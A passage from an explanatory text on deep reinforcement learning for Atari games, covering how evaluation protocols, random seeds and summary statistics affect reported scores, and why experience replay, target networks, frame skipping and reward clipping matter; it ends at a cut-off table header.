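The Brute beat DQN on *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* in the deterministic version, but its scores on both collapsed once the actions became sticky, while DQN's hardly changed. The 2015 test conditions also suggest that DQN was not replaying memorised sequences of actions. The random idle actions at the start are a weak safeguard, because the game is deterministic from then on, and in *Freeway* they have no effect. But the agent also acted at random 5% of the time, which would have interrupted a memorised sequence about once in 20 decisions, or roughly every 1.3 seconds,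 so such a sequence could not have kept working for five minutes.

The same experiments show how much other details of the protocol matter. The 2015 paper reports 5,286 points for DQN on *Seaquest*, whereas Machado and colleagues measured 1,486 after the same 200 million emulator frames. Sticky actions cannot explain the gap, since DQN did as well with them as without. However, the 2015 agent received a signal whenever it lost a life, which helps greatly on *Seaquest*, and its reported score came from the best network in the whole run. Machado and colleagues gave the agent no such signal and averaged its last 100 training episodes, which gives a low score to an agent that peaks early and then gets worse.

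### World records instead of a tester

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) used the human world record as the baseline instead of the games tester's score, and found records for 58 of 61 games. On the usual scale, where the tester is 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%. Rainbow, a 2017 successor to DQN that combined six improvements, had a median of about 200%, a level researchers had called superhuman.

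Toromanoff and colleagues then redefined 100% as the world record. On this scale, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.2%, with two games above the record. When they retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal for lost lives, the median fell to 2.6%, with one game above the record. This 1.6-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both followed the same procedure. Differences in test conditions could therefore account for half or all of the gap between two published agents.

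Time limits also distort comparisons. In games such as *Atlantis* and *Enduro*, a good agent never dies and its score is proportional to the time allowed, so a 30-minute episode gives about six times the score of a five-minute one. Several strong agents have nearly identical scores on *Atlantis* and *Video Pinball* because they all play until time runs out. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend removing the limit and ending an episode only if the agent goes five minutes without any reward. Under this rule, Rainbow's median rose slightly, to 2.8%.

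A world record is a severe standard because it is the best result from many devoted players, often after several hours in one sitting. Most people would also score close to 0% on that scale, so it is a poor way to judge whether an agent plays as well as an ordinary person. The comparison does rule out calling the agent "superhuman" in the sense of beating the best human players, and it reveals failures that are hidden when scores are compared only with the tester's. In *Bowling*, the agent avoided strikes because reward clipping made one large bonus worth no more than a single pin. In *Bank Heist*, it repeatedly collected the same reappearing bonus until time ran out.

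### How much do results vary between runs?

Two runs of the same program with different random seeds differ because the seed determines the initial weights, the exploratory actions and the samples from replay memory. The 2015 paper reports one training run per game. Its error bars show how one trained network's score varied over 30 test episodes, not how much scores would vary between training runs.

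*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) showed how misleading a few runs can be. The researchers trained TRPO, a method for controlling simulated robots, ten times on a task in which a two-legged figure learns to run, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms (p = 0.0016 in a standard test). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so some splits are bound to show a large difference by chance. But a researcher who trains only five times has one such group and cannot tell whether its results were lucky. All the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a guide to choosing the number of runs.

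Scores also depend on how an algorithm is coded. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on the running task, all with two layers of 64 units, and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. These experiments involved neither Atari nor DQN, so they do not measure how uncertain the 2015 scores are. For more direct evidence, Machado and colleagues ran DQN five times on *Asterix*. After 200 million frames, the average score was 2,867 and the standard deviation 1,355, so a single run could easily have scored 1,500 or 4,200.

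### Few runs, many games and the interquartile mean

Researchers hope that averaging over dozens of games will cancel out this noise. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested this on Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 agent steps on each of 26 games. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100, as if each set were a separate study, and calculated each set's median human-normalised score across games.

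The medians varied so much that small studies could easily rank the algorithms wrongly. The published figures probably put two variants of Rainbow, DER and OTR, in the wrong order. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from that for 100 runs by 0.03, over a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a rival. A study that used medians needed about 25 runs to reliably detect a real improvement of 25%, and about 100 runs to detect one of 10%. Even five runs on 50 or more games at the full length of training take over 1,000 days of computing on one graphics processor.

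The choice of which score to report distorted results even more. Some papers gave the highest score an agent reached during training instead of its score at the end. The maximum of several noisy measurements is too high on average, and it tends to rise with the number of measurements. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way a later algorithm, CURL, had been scored, DER did far better than CURL, although the published comparison had put CURL ahead.

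They proposed the interquartile mean, or IQM, as a better summary. It pools the normalised scores from every run on every game, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, the IQM is the mean of the middle 130 of the 260 scores. For example, if the scores are 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 150 and 900%, the mean is 148%, mostly because of the 900% score. The median is 30%, and would stay there if the three lowest scores fell to zero. The IQM is the mean of 10, 20, 40 and 60%, or 32.5%.

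The IQM varies much less between small studies than the median does, because it averages the middle half of the scores instead of using only the one or two in the middle. But it ignores the lowest quarter of the scores, so an agent can fail completely on *Montezuma's Revenge* without lowering its IQM. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend showing the whole distribution of scores as well.

They also recommend a 95% confidence interval, calculated with the bootstrap (unrelated to bootstrapping in Q-learning). This method draws runs at random from those available for each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the IQM. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only three runs per game the interval is too narrow, so the method cannot fully make up for missing data.

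Researchers have taken up parts of this advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the IQM with such intervals as its main measure, because a few unusually high runs can inflate a mean. Some studies still use single runs. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five recent agents with one training seed each, then trained new players entirely inside the game simulators those agents had learned. In four of the five cases, the result in *Pong* dropped by more than 29 points on a scale from −21 to 21. One seed is weak evidence for a small difference, but a drop that large in four separate systems is unlikely to be luck.

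### Do rankings hold at other training lengths?

Even a reliable ranking may apply only to one amount of training. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) compared DQN and six of its successors on Atari 100k and, for several of them, at 200 million emulator frames. Three of the successors, C51, QR-DQN and IQN, predict a whole distribution of possible returns and were among the strongest agents at 200 million frames. The dueling network, a simpler design from 2016, was weaker there. After 100,000 agent steps the order looked quite different:

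| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.8% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Double DQN | 9.2% | 31.7% | 3.4% |
| Prioritised replay | 8.4% | 27.9% | 2.7% |
| Dueling network | 23.0% | 29.2% | 7.6% |
| C51 | 9.4% | 31.1% | 2.7% |
| QR-DQN | 8.2% | 21.7% | 1.9% |
| IQN | 5.3% | 20.5% | 0.9% |

Korkmaz explains the reversal with a theoretical result about linear value functions. The total loss from imperfect play over K episodes grows roughly as d√K + √d × I × K, where d is the number of features and I measures how badly the features can fit the true values. The first term is the loss from learning the weights, and the second is the lasting loss from a poor fit. For a small model with d = 10 and I = 0.1 and a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.01, the losses after 100 episodes are about 132 and 1,010. After a million episodes they are about 326,000 and 200,000, so the large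 model is now better. The formula describes the hardest problems in a class of simple ones, so it makes the reversal in Atari plausible but doesn't predict where it occurs.

Many papers on learning from little data compared their agents with Rainbow, assuming that the best agent at 200 million frames would also be the best at 100,000 steps. DrQ, an agent built on the dueling network, had a reported gain of 82% over Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER). Korkmaz found that it gained only 11% over the plain dueling network, and a later reproduction of DrQ scored below that network.

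Two things weaken the case for the dueling network. It leads on the median and the 20th percentile but trails double DQN and C51 on the mean. Korkmaz also ran all the baselines with DrQ's settings, which DrQ's developers chose for an agent that already contained a dueling network, so they may favour that design. The main argument doesn't depend on which algorithm comes first. Korkmaz mostly disputes inferring short-training results from long-training ones, but a reversal in the rankings equally undermines inferring success at 200 million frames from success at 100,000 steps. DQN came last on all three measures, so the claim that its successors improved on it holds at the short budget too, although IQN's lead over it on the median is within the margin of error.

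### Which early conclusions survive?

Machado and colleagues provided the best check on the 2015 study by repeating it with sticky actions, training DQN five times on each of 60 games. It learned to play a wide range of them, again with a single set of settings. The central claim, that one algorithm can learn many different games from the screen and the score, therefore does not depend on one lucky run or on deterministic games. DQN again made little progress on *Asteroids*, *Pitfall!* and *Tennis*, and it still did not learn to score reliably in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

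Learning was less steady than the 2015 scores imply. DQN had its highest score at the end of training in only 35 of the 60 games, and its scores improved by a statistically significant amount between 100 and 200 million frames in only 18. With five runs per game, the test could have missed some real improvements.

DQN clearly beat the linear learners of 2012 and 2013, since gaps such as 168 points to 6 in *Breakout* are far too wide for seeds or test conditions to explain. But it had no overall lead over a linear learner that used Blob-PROST, a better set of features that Liang and colleagues designed in 2016. When Machado and colleagues trained the two under the same conditions, DQN was ahead in fewer than 20% of the games after 10 million frames, the two were comparable after 100 million, and at the end each was better in the same number of games. A linear layer fed with raw pixels had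 done badly in the 2015 test, so the deep network did supply something essential, but people who knew what Atari screens look like could supply much of it by hand.

The 2015 paper's "human-level" claim holds only as a comparison with one tester after two hours of practice. Small differences between DQN's successors are the least reliable of the early results, because many were measured with only a handful of runs, under different time limits, or using the best network from each run.

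## Why do experience replay and target networks help, and are they necessary?

DQN combined a deep network with experience replay and a target network. Mnih and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the method's success depended critically on experience replay, and they added the target network to make training more stable. Researchers have since tested both techniques, and several later agents use neither.

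### The deadly triad

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad" because it can make value estimates grow without limit. DQN uses all three. It estimates values with a neural network, trains those estimates towards targets that contain other estimates, and learns about good play using data from older and more exploratory versions of itself.

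An example with two states and one weight is enough to show the danger. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trace it to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. Suppose state A leads to state B, B ends the episode, and every reward is zero. The agent estimates the value of A as w and the value of B as 2w, so the correct weight is 0. Now suppose it trains only on the step from A to B, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1. The target for A is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which is 0.98w above the current estimate, and the update is

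w ← w + 0.1 × 0.98w = 1.098w

Each update that raises the estimate for A raises the estimate for B twice as much, so the target rises faster than the estimate for A. If w starts at 1, it exceeds 11,000 after 100 updates.

The growth stops if any part of the triad is missing. With a table, A and B have separate entries, and A's entry settles at 0.99 times B's. Without bootstrapping, the agent trains A towards the actual return of 0, and w shrinks by 10% per update. If the agent trains on B as often as on A, as it would by learning from its own play, w also shrinks. B ends the episode, so its target is 0 and its error is −2w. B's estimate changes twice as much as w, so the update changes w by 0.1 × 2 × (−2w) = −0.4w. One update of each state multiplies w by 1.098 × 0.6 = 0.659.

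With a target network, the target for A instead stays at 1.98 times the old weight, and w moves towards that value until the weight is next copied, when the target jumps again.

| Training scheme | w after 100 updates | w after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 11,500 | 4 × 10⁴⁰ |
| A only, target network copied every 10 updates | 139 | 3 × 10²¹ |
| A only, target network copied every 100 updates | 1.98 | 926 |
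| A and B in turn | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

The target network only delays the growth, whereas balanced sampling stops it. Sampling both states equally is not always balanced enough to prevent divergence, though. In the version that van Hasselt and colleagues study, B leads back to itself instead of ending the episode. Its target is then 1.98w against an estimate of 2w, so an update of B reduces w by only 0.4%, and it takes 24 of them to undo one update of A. An agent learning from its own play would make those updates because it would stay in B.

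Stanford's lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* give the rule that any two parts of the triad are safe together. But Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built a nonlinear approximator that could diverge even on data in its natural order, so for a neural network, learning from the agent's own current play lowers the risk of divergence without removing it.

### DeepMind's reasons

Mnih and colleagues used replay to break up the correlation between successive screens and to keep the agent's most recent behavior from dominating its training data. They also noted that replay lets the agent use each transition in many updates, so it learns more from the same amount of play.

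Replay also requires an off-policy learning rule, because the stored transitions come from older versions of the network. This is why DQN uses Q-learning. Replay breaks up the correlations between transitions, but it also makes the data more off-policy, which is one element of the triad. It is unclear from theory alone which effect is larger.

The target network was meant to delay the feedback between an estimate and its own target. Riedmiller's NFQ already did this by holding its targets fixed for a whole round of training, but Mnih and colleagues considered it too inefficient for large networks because it trained a new network in each of hundreds of rounds.

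### What happened when DeepMind removed them

Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on five games with and without each device, for 10 million frames and at three learning rates. They tested each agent after every 250,000 frames and reported its highest average score. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, of a Stanford course, lists the results:

| Game | Neither device | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
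|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| *Enduro* | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| *River Raid* | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| *Seaquest* | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| *Space Invaders* | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay made the larger difference in four of the five games. On *Breakout*, replay alone raised the score from 3 to 241, while the target network alone raised it only to 10. The exception was *Seaquest*, where the agent scored 1,003 with only a target network and 823 with only replay. On every game, using both raised the score by more than the sum of their separate gains. This excess was largest relative to the score on *Seaquest*, where adding the separate gains to the baseline score gives about 1,550, but the full agent scored 2,894.

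Brunskill also lists a linear agent, which scored higher on *Enduro*, *River Raid* and *Seaquest* than a deep network trained without experience replay or a target network, and concludes that using a deep network alone sometimes hurt performance. However, the linear agent in the 2015 experiment had both replay and a target network. Its higher scores are therefore evidence that these two methods help, but little evidence about how linear and deep networks compare.

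The test favours the full agent somewhat. Mnih and colleagues had chosen DQN's settings partly on three of these games, *Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*. In the test they varied only the learning rate, so the agents without the devices otherwise used DQN's standard settings. The agents trained for only ten million frames, a fifth of the normal run, and their reported scores were the highest of 40 tests, which exaggerates how well an unstable agent plays. None of this could explain a gap of 317 to 3, but a gap like the one between 831 and 1,006 on *Enduro* might not appear in another run. Removing replay stops both the reuse and the mixing of data, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

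### How often DQN variants diverge

To measure the triad's effects directly, Van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 games, with three runs of each variant per game and about 20 million emulator frames per run. Because DQN's true values lie between −100 and 100, they classed a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate went outside that range. Estimates often did, but they did not grow without limit in any of the more than 57,000 runs.

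Learning was most stable when the target network supplied the next action's value. Value estimates went out of range in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which has no target network, and in 33% of runs when the target network chose the next action but the current network supplied its value. They went out of range in about 10% of runs with double Q-learning, one of the variants that took the value from the target network.

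They also varied each part of the triad:

- To reduce bootstrapping, they used multi-step returns, which add up several real rewards before the estimate. For plain Q-learning, soft divergence fell from 94% of runs with one reward to 21% with ten.
- To make the data more off-policy, they used prioritised replay, which samples transitions with large errors more often. Soft divergence rose from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning, and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning.
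- To make the approximator more flexible, they enlarged the network. They expected this to help, since a very flexible network should behave more like a table, but soft divergence in plain Q-learning rose from 53% to 67%. The larger networks still played better.

Many estimates rose above a million and then came back into the plausible range. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the two-state example, in the version where B loops, by adding one more adjustable number, u, so that the value of each state became w × (feature + u). When training changed both w and u, the estimates at first seemed to diverge, then returned to the correct value of 0. A network has far more adjustable numbers, which may be why permanent divergence is rare in practice.

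Runs with impossibly high value estimates generally played worse, although a few did reasonably well with values around 1,000, because inflating the estimates for all actions alike does not change how the actions rank.

The best of the 336 variants used ten-step returns, a large network, uniform replay and no target network. It was picked from many variants after only a tenth of the usual training, so it is weak evidence about full-length runs. But it suggests that longer returns can provide much of the target network's benefit. All 336 variants kept a replay memory of a million transitions, so the study provides no evidence about training without replay.

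An estimate can also be badly wrong without leaving the range of −100 to 100. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that begins when an action earns a reward. Successive screens look alike, and the network has a separate output for each action, so raising that action's value on one screen also raises it on the next. The maximum in the target then tends to pick the same action again, and its value rises further. If the agent replayed one such transition endlessly, the estimate would approach r / (1 − γ), which is 100 for a clipped reward of 1. The soft-divergence count would miss this error because 100 is the limit of the plausible range. As evidence that the loop occurs in practice, the paper reports that in *Alien* the action picked in the target matched the action just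 taken much more often than chance would predict.

### How much to remember, and how old it may be

Most later agents kept the replay memory of a million transitions. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, argued that researchers had not changed this size because complicated agents hide its effect. They found that in simpler systems, a memory that is too small or too large can badly hurt learning.

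One drawback of a large memory is that new transitions wait longer before the network trains on them. DQN draws an average of eight samples per agent step from a million transitions, so each transition waits about 125,000 steps on average, which is more than two hours of game time. To address this delay, Zhang and Sutton proposed combined experience replay, which puts the newest transition into every minibatch.

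Enlarging the memory gives the agent more varied data, but the data also come from older versions of the policy. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) separates these two effects. DQN's oldest transition is 250,000 updates old. With ten million transitions and the same rate of updates, the oldest would be 2.5 million updates old. An agent can hold the age at 250,000 only by updating ten times less often. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) summarizes the finding that performance improves with a larger memory and also with fresher data. However, agents with multi-step returns gained from a larger memory, while plain DQN did not.

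These results are consistent with Zhang and Sutton's. A large replay memory can help by holding more varied experience and hurt by holding older experience. Which effect is stronger depends on the rest of the agent.

### Parallel players instead of replay

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) replaced the replay memory with many simultaneous games. Its best-known agent, A3C, played 16 copies of a game, one on each core of an ordinary processor. In each copy, it played up to five steps, calculated how the weights should change, and applied the change to a shared network without waiting for the other copies. The copies were at different points in the game, so successive updates came from different situations, much as they do with random samples from a replay memory.

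A3C is an actor-critic method that trains one output to choose actions and another to estimate the value of the state. Because it learns about the policy it is currently following, it removes the off-policy part of the triad, a remedy Plaat also mentions. A3C uses up to five real rewards before bootstrapping and has no target network, although the asynchronous version of Q-learning in the same paper kept one.

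A strong Atari agent does not need replay. A3C, which used parallel play instead, had a mean human-normalised score of 497% and a median of 117% over 57 games after four days of training without a graphics processor. DQN had a mean of 122% and a median of 48% after eight days on a graphics processor. The comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing replay with parallel play, because A3C also used a different learning rule and longer returns.

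In 2026 the paper won the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) Test of Time award, which honours work from ten years earlier. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) highlighted the idea that parallel players stabilise learning, and credited asynchronous reinforcement learning with a major part in the later training of language models.

### Q-learning with neither device

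A3C avoided part of the triad. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) kept all of it and looked for another way to control the feedback. They asked when an update is a contraction, meaning that it is certain to shrink the largest error in the estimates. The update in the two-state example is not a contraction, because it multiplies the error by 1.098. They designed their algorithm around the contraction condition, and it learned stably on simulated robots without a target network, with scores near or above the best of the time.

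*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduced PQN, short for parallelised Q-network, which drops the replay memory as well. PQN runs many copies of a game in parallel on a graphics processor, 128 of them for Atari, and discards the fresh data after training on it. Its targets combine returns of several lengths.

PQN relies on layer normalisation to stay stable. This rescales a layer's outputs for each input to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The two-state example suggests why this helps. B's feature is twice the size of A's, so an update that raises A's estimate by 1 raises B's by 2. If every state's list of features had the same overall size, an update that raised one state's estimate by 1 could not raise another's by more than 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target would then rise by at most 0.99, and the estimate would catch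 up with it.

That argument covers only the last layer of weights. Gallici and colleagues proved that, with suitable regularisation, layer normalisation can make temporal-difference learning converge without a target network or replay, even on off-policy data. In their experiments, PQN was competitive with Rainbow on Atari and trained up to 50 times faster than DQN in computing time. This speedup depends on a simulator that can run many games at once.

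The agents in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood, 2024) also learn without parallel games. They play one game at a time, make one update from each transition as it arrives, and then discard the transition.

Existing algorithms usually failed under these conditions. Elsayed and colleagues got theirs to work by using layer normalisation, rescaling the inputs and rewards, and starting with most of the weights at zero. They also used an optimiser that shortens any update likely to overshoot its target, and eligibility traces, a fading record of recent gradients that lets a reward immediately adjust the estimates for earlier moves. With one set of hyperparameters, the agents learned both Atari games and simulated robot control. On a simulated dog, their actor-critic version outperformed every earlier method that does not learn a model of the environment.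 Because they made several changes together, they did not identify a single replacement for replay.

### Improving the devices instead

Most researchers have kept replay and target networks and tried to reduce their drawbacks. Target networks slow learning. Unless the network generalises from one screen to the next, the effect of a reward moves back by only one agent step each time the algorithm copies the weights. A reward would then influence a decision 100 steps earlier only after 100 copies, which take a million agent steps in DQN.

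Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far DQN's targets lag behind by recording its weights between one copy to the target network and the next, in four miniature versions of Atari games. In 98% of the snapshots, the current network was already closer to the next target network than the existing target network was. The current network can therefore indicate where the targets are going, even though it is too unstable to supply them.

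The TARL method draws twice as many transitions as it needs, computes a target for each with both the target network and the current network, and trains on the half with the highest agreement scores. Suppose the estimate is 9.5 and the target network gives a target of 10.9. If the current network gives 11.5, its increase is at least as large, and the transition gets the top score of 1. If it gives 10.2, its increase is half as large, and the score is 0.5. If it gives 9.0, a decrease, the score falls to about 0.2. Training still uses the target network's target.

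TARL raised double DQN's peak score in eight of ten Atari games, with a median gain of 38%, and added about 3% to the running time. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from 4% to 99%, and peak scores overstate how well unstable agents perform. But a measure covering all of training improved on all ten games, so the benefit is probably real.

Replay requires storage, and the obvious way to reduce it is to keep fewer transitions. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) explains why that can fail. If the memory keeps only every tenth transition, the agent trains on a state but may never train on the next one, whose value goes into the target. The same fault occurs in the two-state example, where the agent updates A and never B. In a pinball simulation, a learner with 100 isolated transitions diverged.

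Endpoint Replay joins each run of ten steps into one long transition, which starts where the previous one ended. The agent therefore trains on every state whose value it uses in a target, and in the pinball test it learned the correct values. The full method also keeps a small memory of recent transitions and gives more weight to errors that raise an estimate, because rewards collected by older policies understate what the current one could achieve. On twelve Atari games, it matched the standard memory using at most a tenth of the storage.

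### What each device is for

Parallel games can supply varied data as well as replay does if the agent can run many copies of its environment, but they don't replace the reuse of experience. DQN trains on each transition about eight times, so an agent without replay needs either more experience or a better way of learning from each transition. This matters little in an emulator that runs a hundred times faster than real time, but a great deal on a physical machine. A large replay memory also keeps rare successes available for a long time, which Panahi and colleagues consider critical in games where rewards are hard to find.

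The target network slows the feedback between an estimate and its own target, which gives other updates time to correct an error before it grows. The delay does not help in the two-state example, because no other update ever corrects the error. In Atari games, the agent usually trains on the states that its targets depend on, so these corrections can happen. Layer normalisation, longer returns and limits on update size weaken the same feedback without the delay, and agents that use them well can manage without a target network. The 2015 DQN had only one of these, error clipping, and it scored best with both experience replay and a target network on all five games in the ablation.

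## How raw was the experience?

DQN learned from screen images and the score, without being told what a ball or an enemy looks like. However, its designers chose a network suited to images, showed it four frames at a time, repeated each of its actions for four frames, clipped its rewards and ended a training episode whenever it lost a life. Some of these choices mainly save computation, but others rely on knowledge about Atari games that may not apply to other tasks. The emulator also made learning easier, because it provided every change in score exactly and immediately, and paused the game while the agent computed its next move.

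Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) tested the value of such choices in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built an actor-critic agent that learned or adapted several of these parts itself, and trained it on 57 Atari games with eight runs per game. They then compared it with versions in which they restored one fixed part or removed it entirely.

### What four frames can show

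In *Frostbite* the player jumps between drifting icebergs, and a single frame does not show which way they are drifting. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, considered the 49 games of the 2015 study and could not identify any in which the last four frames lacked information important to the player. This was a judgement rather than a proof, and it depends on the choice of games. In blackjack, for example, the dealer's cards are hidden and no number of recent frames would reveal them, but the emulator did not support blackjack.

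The alternative is a network with memory. Hausknecht and Stone replaced DQN's layer of 512 units with an LSTM of the same size, a recurrent layer that learns what information to carry from one step to the next. This network received one frame at a time and trained on sequences of ten steps. On nine ordinary games it did about as well overall as their own version of DQN, though it scored much higher on *Frostbite* (2,875 against 519) and much lower on *Beam Rider* (3,269 against 6,923).

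They then made the games flicker by blanking each screen with a probability of one half. An agent needs at least two visible screens to tell where a ball is heading, and a stack of four screens has fewer than two visible in 5 cases out of 16. On flickering *Pong*, the recurrent agent averaged 12.1 points and DQN −9.9. Across ten flickering games, however, the recurrent agent had no systematic advantage, and on *Beam Rider* it did much worse. It had a clearer advantage when the screens began to flicker only after training, keeping more of its original score than DQN did.

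Hessel and colleagues fed an LSTM network full-colour frames at their original size, without stacking them. It did better than a network with the standard preprocessing. Frame stacking is therefore convenient but not necessary in these games. It takes little computation, but it would fail in a task that requires the agent to remember something from a few seconds ago.

### How long to hold an action

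DQN repeated each action for four frames mainly to save computation, but the number of frames also affects the scores. *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2015) trained players for six games by neuroevolution, which tests a population of networks and breeds from the best. The players skipped 0, 20, 60 or 180 frames between decisions. The best *Seaquest* players skipped 180 frames, or about three seconds, while the best *Space Invaders* and *Beam Rider* players skipped 60. *Pong* and *Breakout* needed frequent decisions, and *Breakout* players that skipped 180 frames always scored 0. These players received hand-made object features instead of pixels, so the best values for DQN may differ. But *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) also found that long skips hurt *Breakout* scores, using agents that read the console's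 memory. Holding each action for 8 frames was slightly worse than 4, and 30 was far worse.

Repeating each action for several frames can help because it reduces the number of decisions between an action and its reward. A reward seven seconds away is 420 emulator frames away but only 105 agent steps if the agent decides on every fourth frame. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward then keeps 35% of its value, compared with 1.5% if the agent decides on every frame. A higher discount factor would correct the extra discounting, but one-step bootstrapping would still have to pass the value back through four times as many estimates.

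The cost is that the agent cannot change its mind in between. Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, measure it with a quantity they call the price of inertia:

price of inertia = the largest value, over all states s and actions a, of Q(s, a) − Q(s, a, a)

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a once and then acting optimally, and Q(s, a, a) is the return from taking it twice before doing so. The loss from one unwanted repetition is small if the agent can recover, and large if the repetition can end the game. This loss gives a bound on the overall loss from repeating actions, which the gain from a shorter task can outweigh.

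An agent can also learn how long to hold each action, as *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016) proposed for DQN. In tests by Hessel and colleagues, an agent that learned this did almost as well as one that repeated every action four times. An agent that acted on every frame kept up for the first 100 million frames and then levelled off, perhaps because it explored less. Four repetitions was a good setting for Atari as a whole, but not the best for every game.

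### Counting points instead of adding them

Reward clipping changes the problem the agent learns to solve. Suppose a *Ms. Pac-Man* player has time either to eat three pellets worth 25 points each or to catch one ghost worth 200. The ghost is the better choice, by 200 points to 75. After clipping, every pellet and every ghost is worth 1, so an agent that learned the clipped problem perfectly would eat the pellets for a reward of 3 rather than catch the ghost for a reward of 1.

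In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) measured the typical size of double DQN's gradients on 57 games to see how well reward clipping lets one learning rate serve every game. With raw rewards, the typical sizes for 95% of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping reduced that range to almost four.

Their alternative, Pop-Art, reduced it to less than two without changing the rewards. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the training targets, and trains the network on (target − μ) / σ. Whenever μ and σ change, it adjusts the last layer to keep the estimates the same. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1 and the network's output is 5, and a large reward then moves μ to 20 and σ to 10. Pop-Art divides the last layer's weights and bias by 10 and subtracts 2 from the bias, so the output becomes −1.5. The estimate is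 still 20 + 10 × (−1.5) = 5.

Double DQN with Pop-Art did at least as well as the version with clipped rewards on 32 of the 57 games, with a median gain of 0.4%, but individual games showed large differences in both directions. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In *Time Pilot*, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly and move to the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the Pop-Art agent's lower score partly to the discount factor, which makes both agents short-sighted.

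Other experiments confirm that clipping solves a real problem with the scale of rewards. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested an actor-critic agent on the toy game Catch with all rewards multiplied by 1,000. The agent scored 0.996 with Pop-Art and 0.002 without it, but neither version learned when the rewards were divided by 1,000. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games. With Pop-Art, its median human-normalised score was 110% on clipped rewards and 101% on raw ones. Without Pop-Art, the baseline reached barely 60% on clipped rewards and close to 0% on raw ones.

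When Hessel and colleagues compared clipping with rescaling by Pop-Art, clipping kept a clear lead overall, although Pop-Art did much better in a few games such as *Centipede*. Clipping probably led because it steers the agent towards collecting many rewards regardless of their size, which happens to be a good strategy in many Atari games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) gives the same explanation. Instead of clipping or Pop-Art, many later agents that learn from raw rewards compress large targets with a squashing function, which performed significantly better than Pop-Art on Atari, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

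Hints of this kind can hurt performance on other tasks. Hessel and colleagues moved two agents to 28 simulated control tasks without further tuning. One kept the usual Atari settings, and the other, which used the learned replacements, did much better on average.

### Did the network have to learn its features?

Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, identified three assumptions in the design of DQN's network: patterns matter wherever they appear on the screen, recent movement matters, and small groups of pixels form objects. They built these assumptions, one at a time, into fixed yes-or-no features for a linear learner.

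The starting point was the coloured tiles of 2012. B-PROS adds relative positions, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, anywhere on the screen. B-PROST also compares the current screen with the one five frames earlier. Blob-PROST replaces single pixels with connected patches of one colour. The table gives average scores over 24 runs of 200 million frames each.

| Game | B-PROS | B-PROST | Blob-PROST |
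|---|---|---|---|
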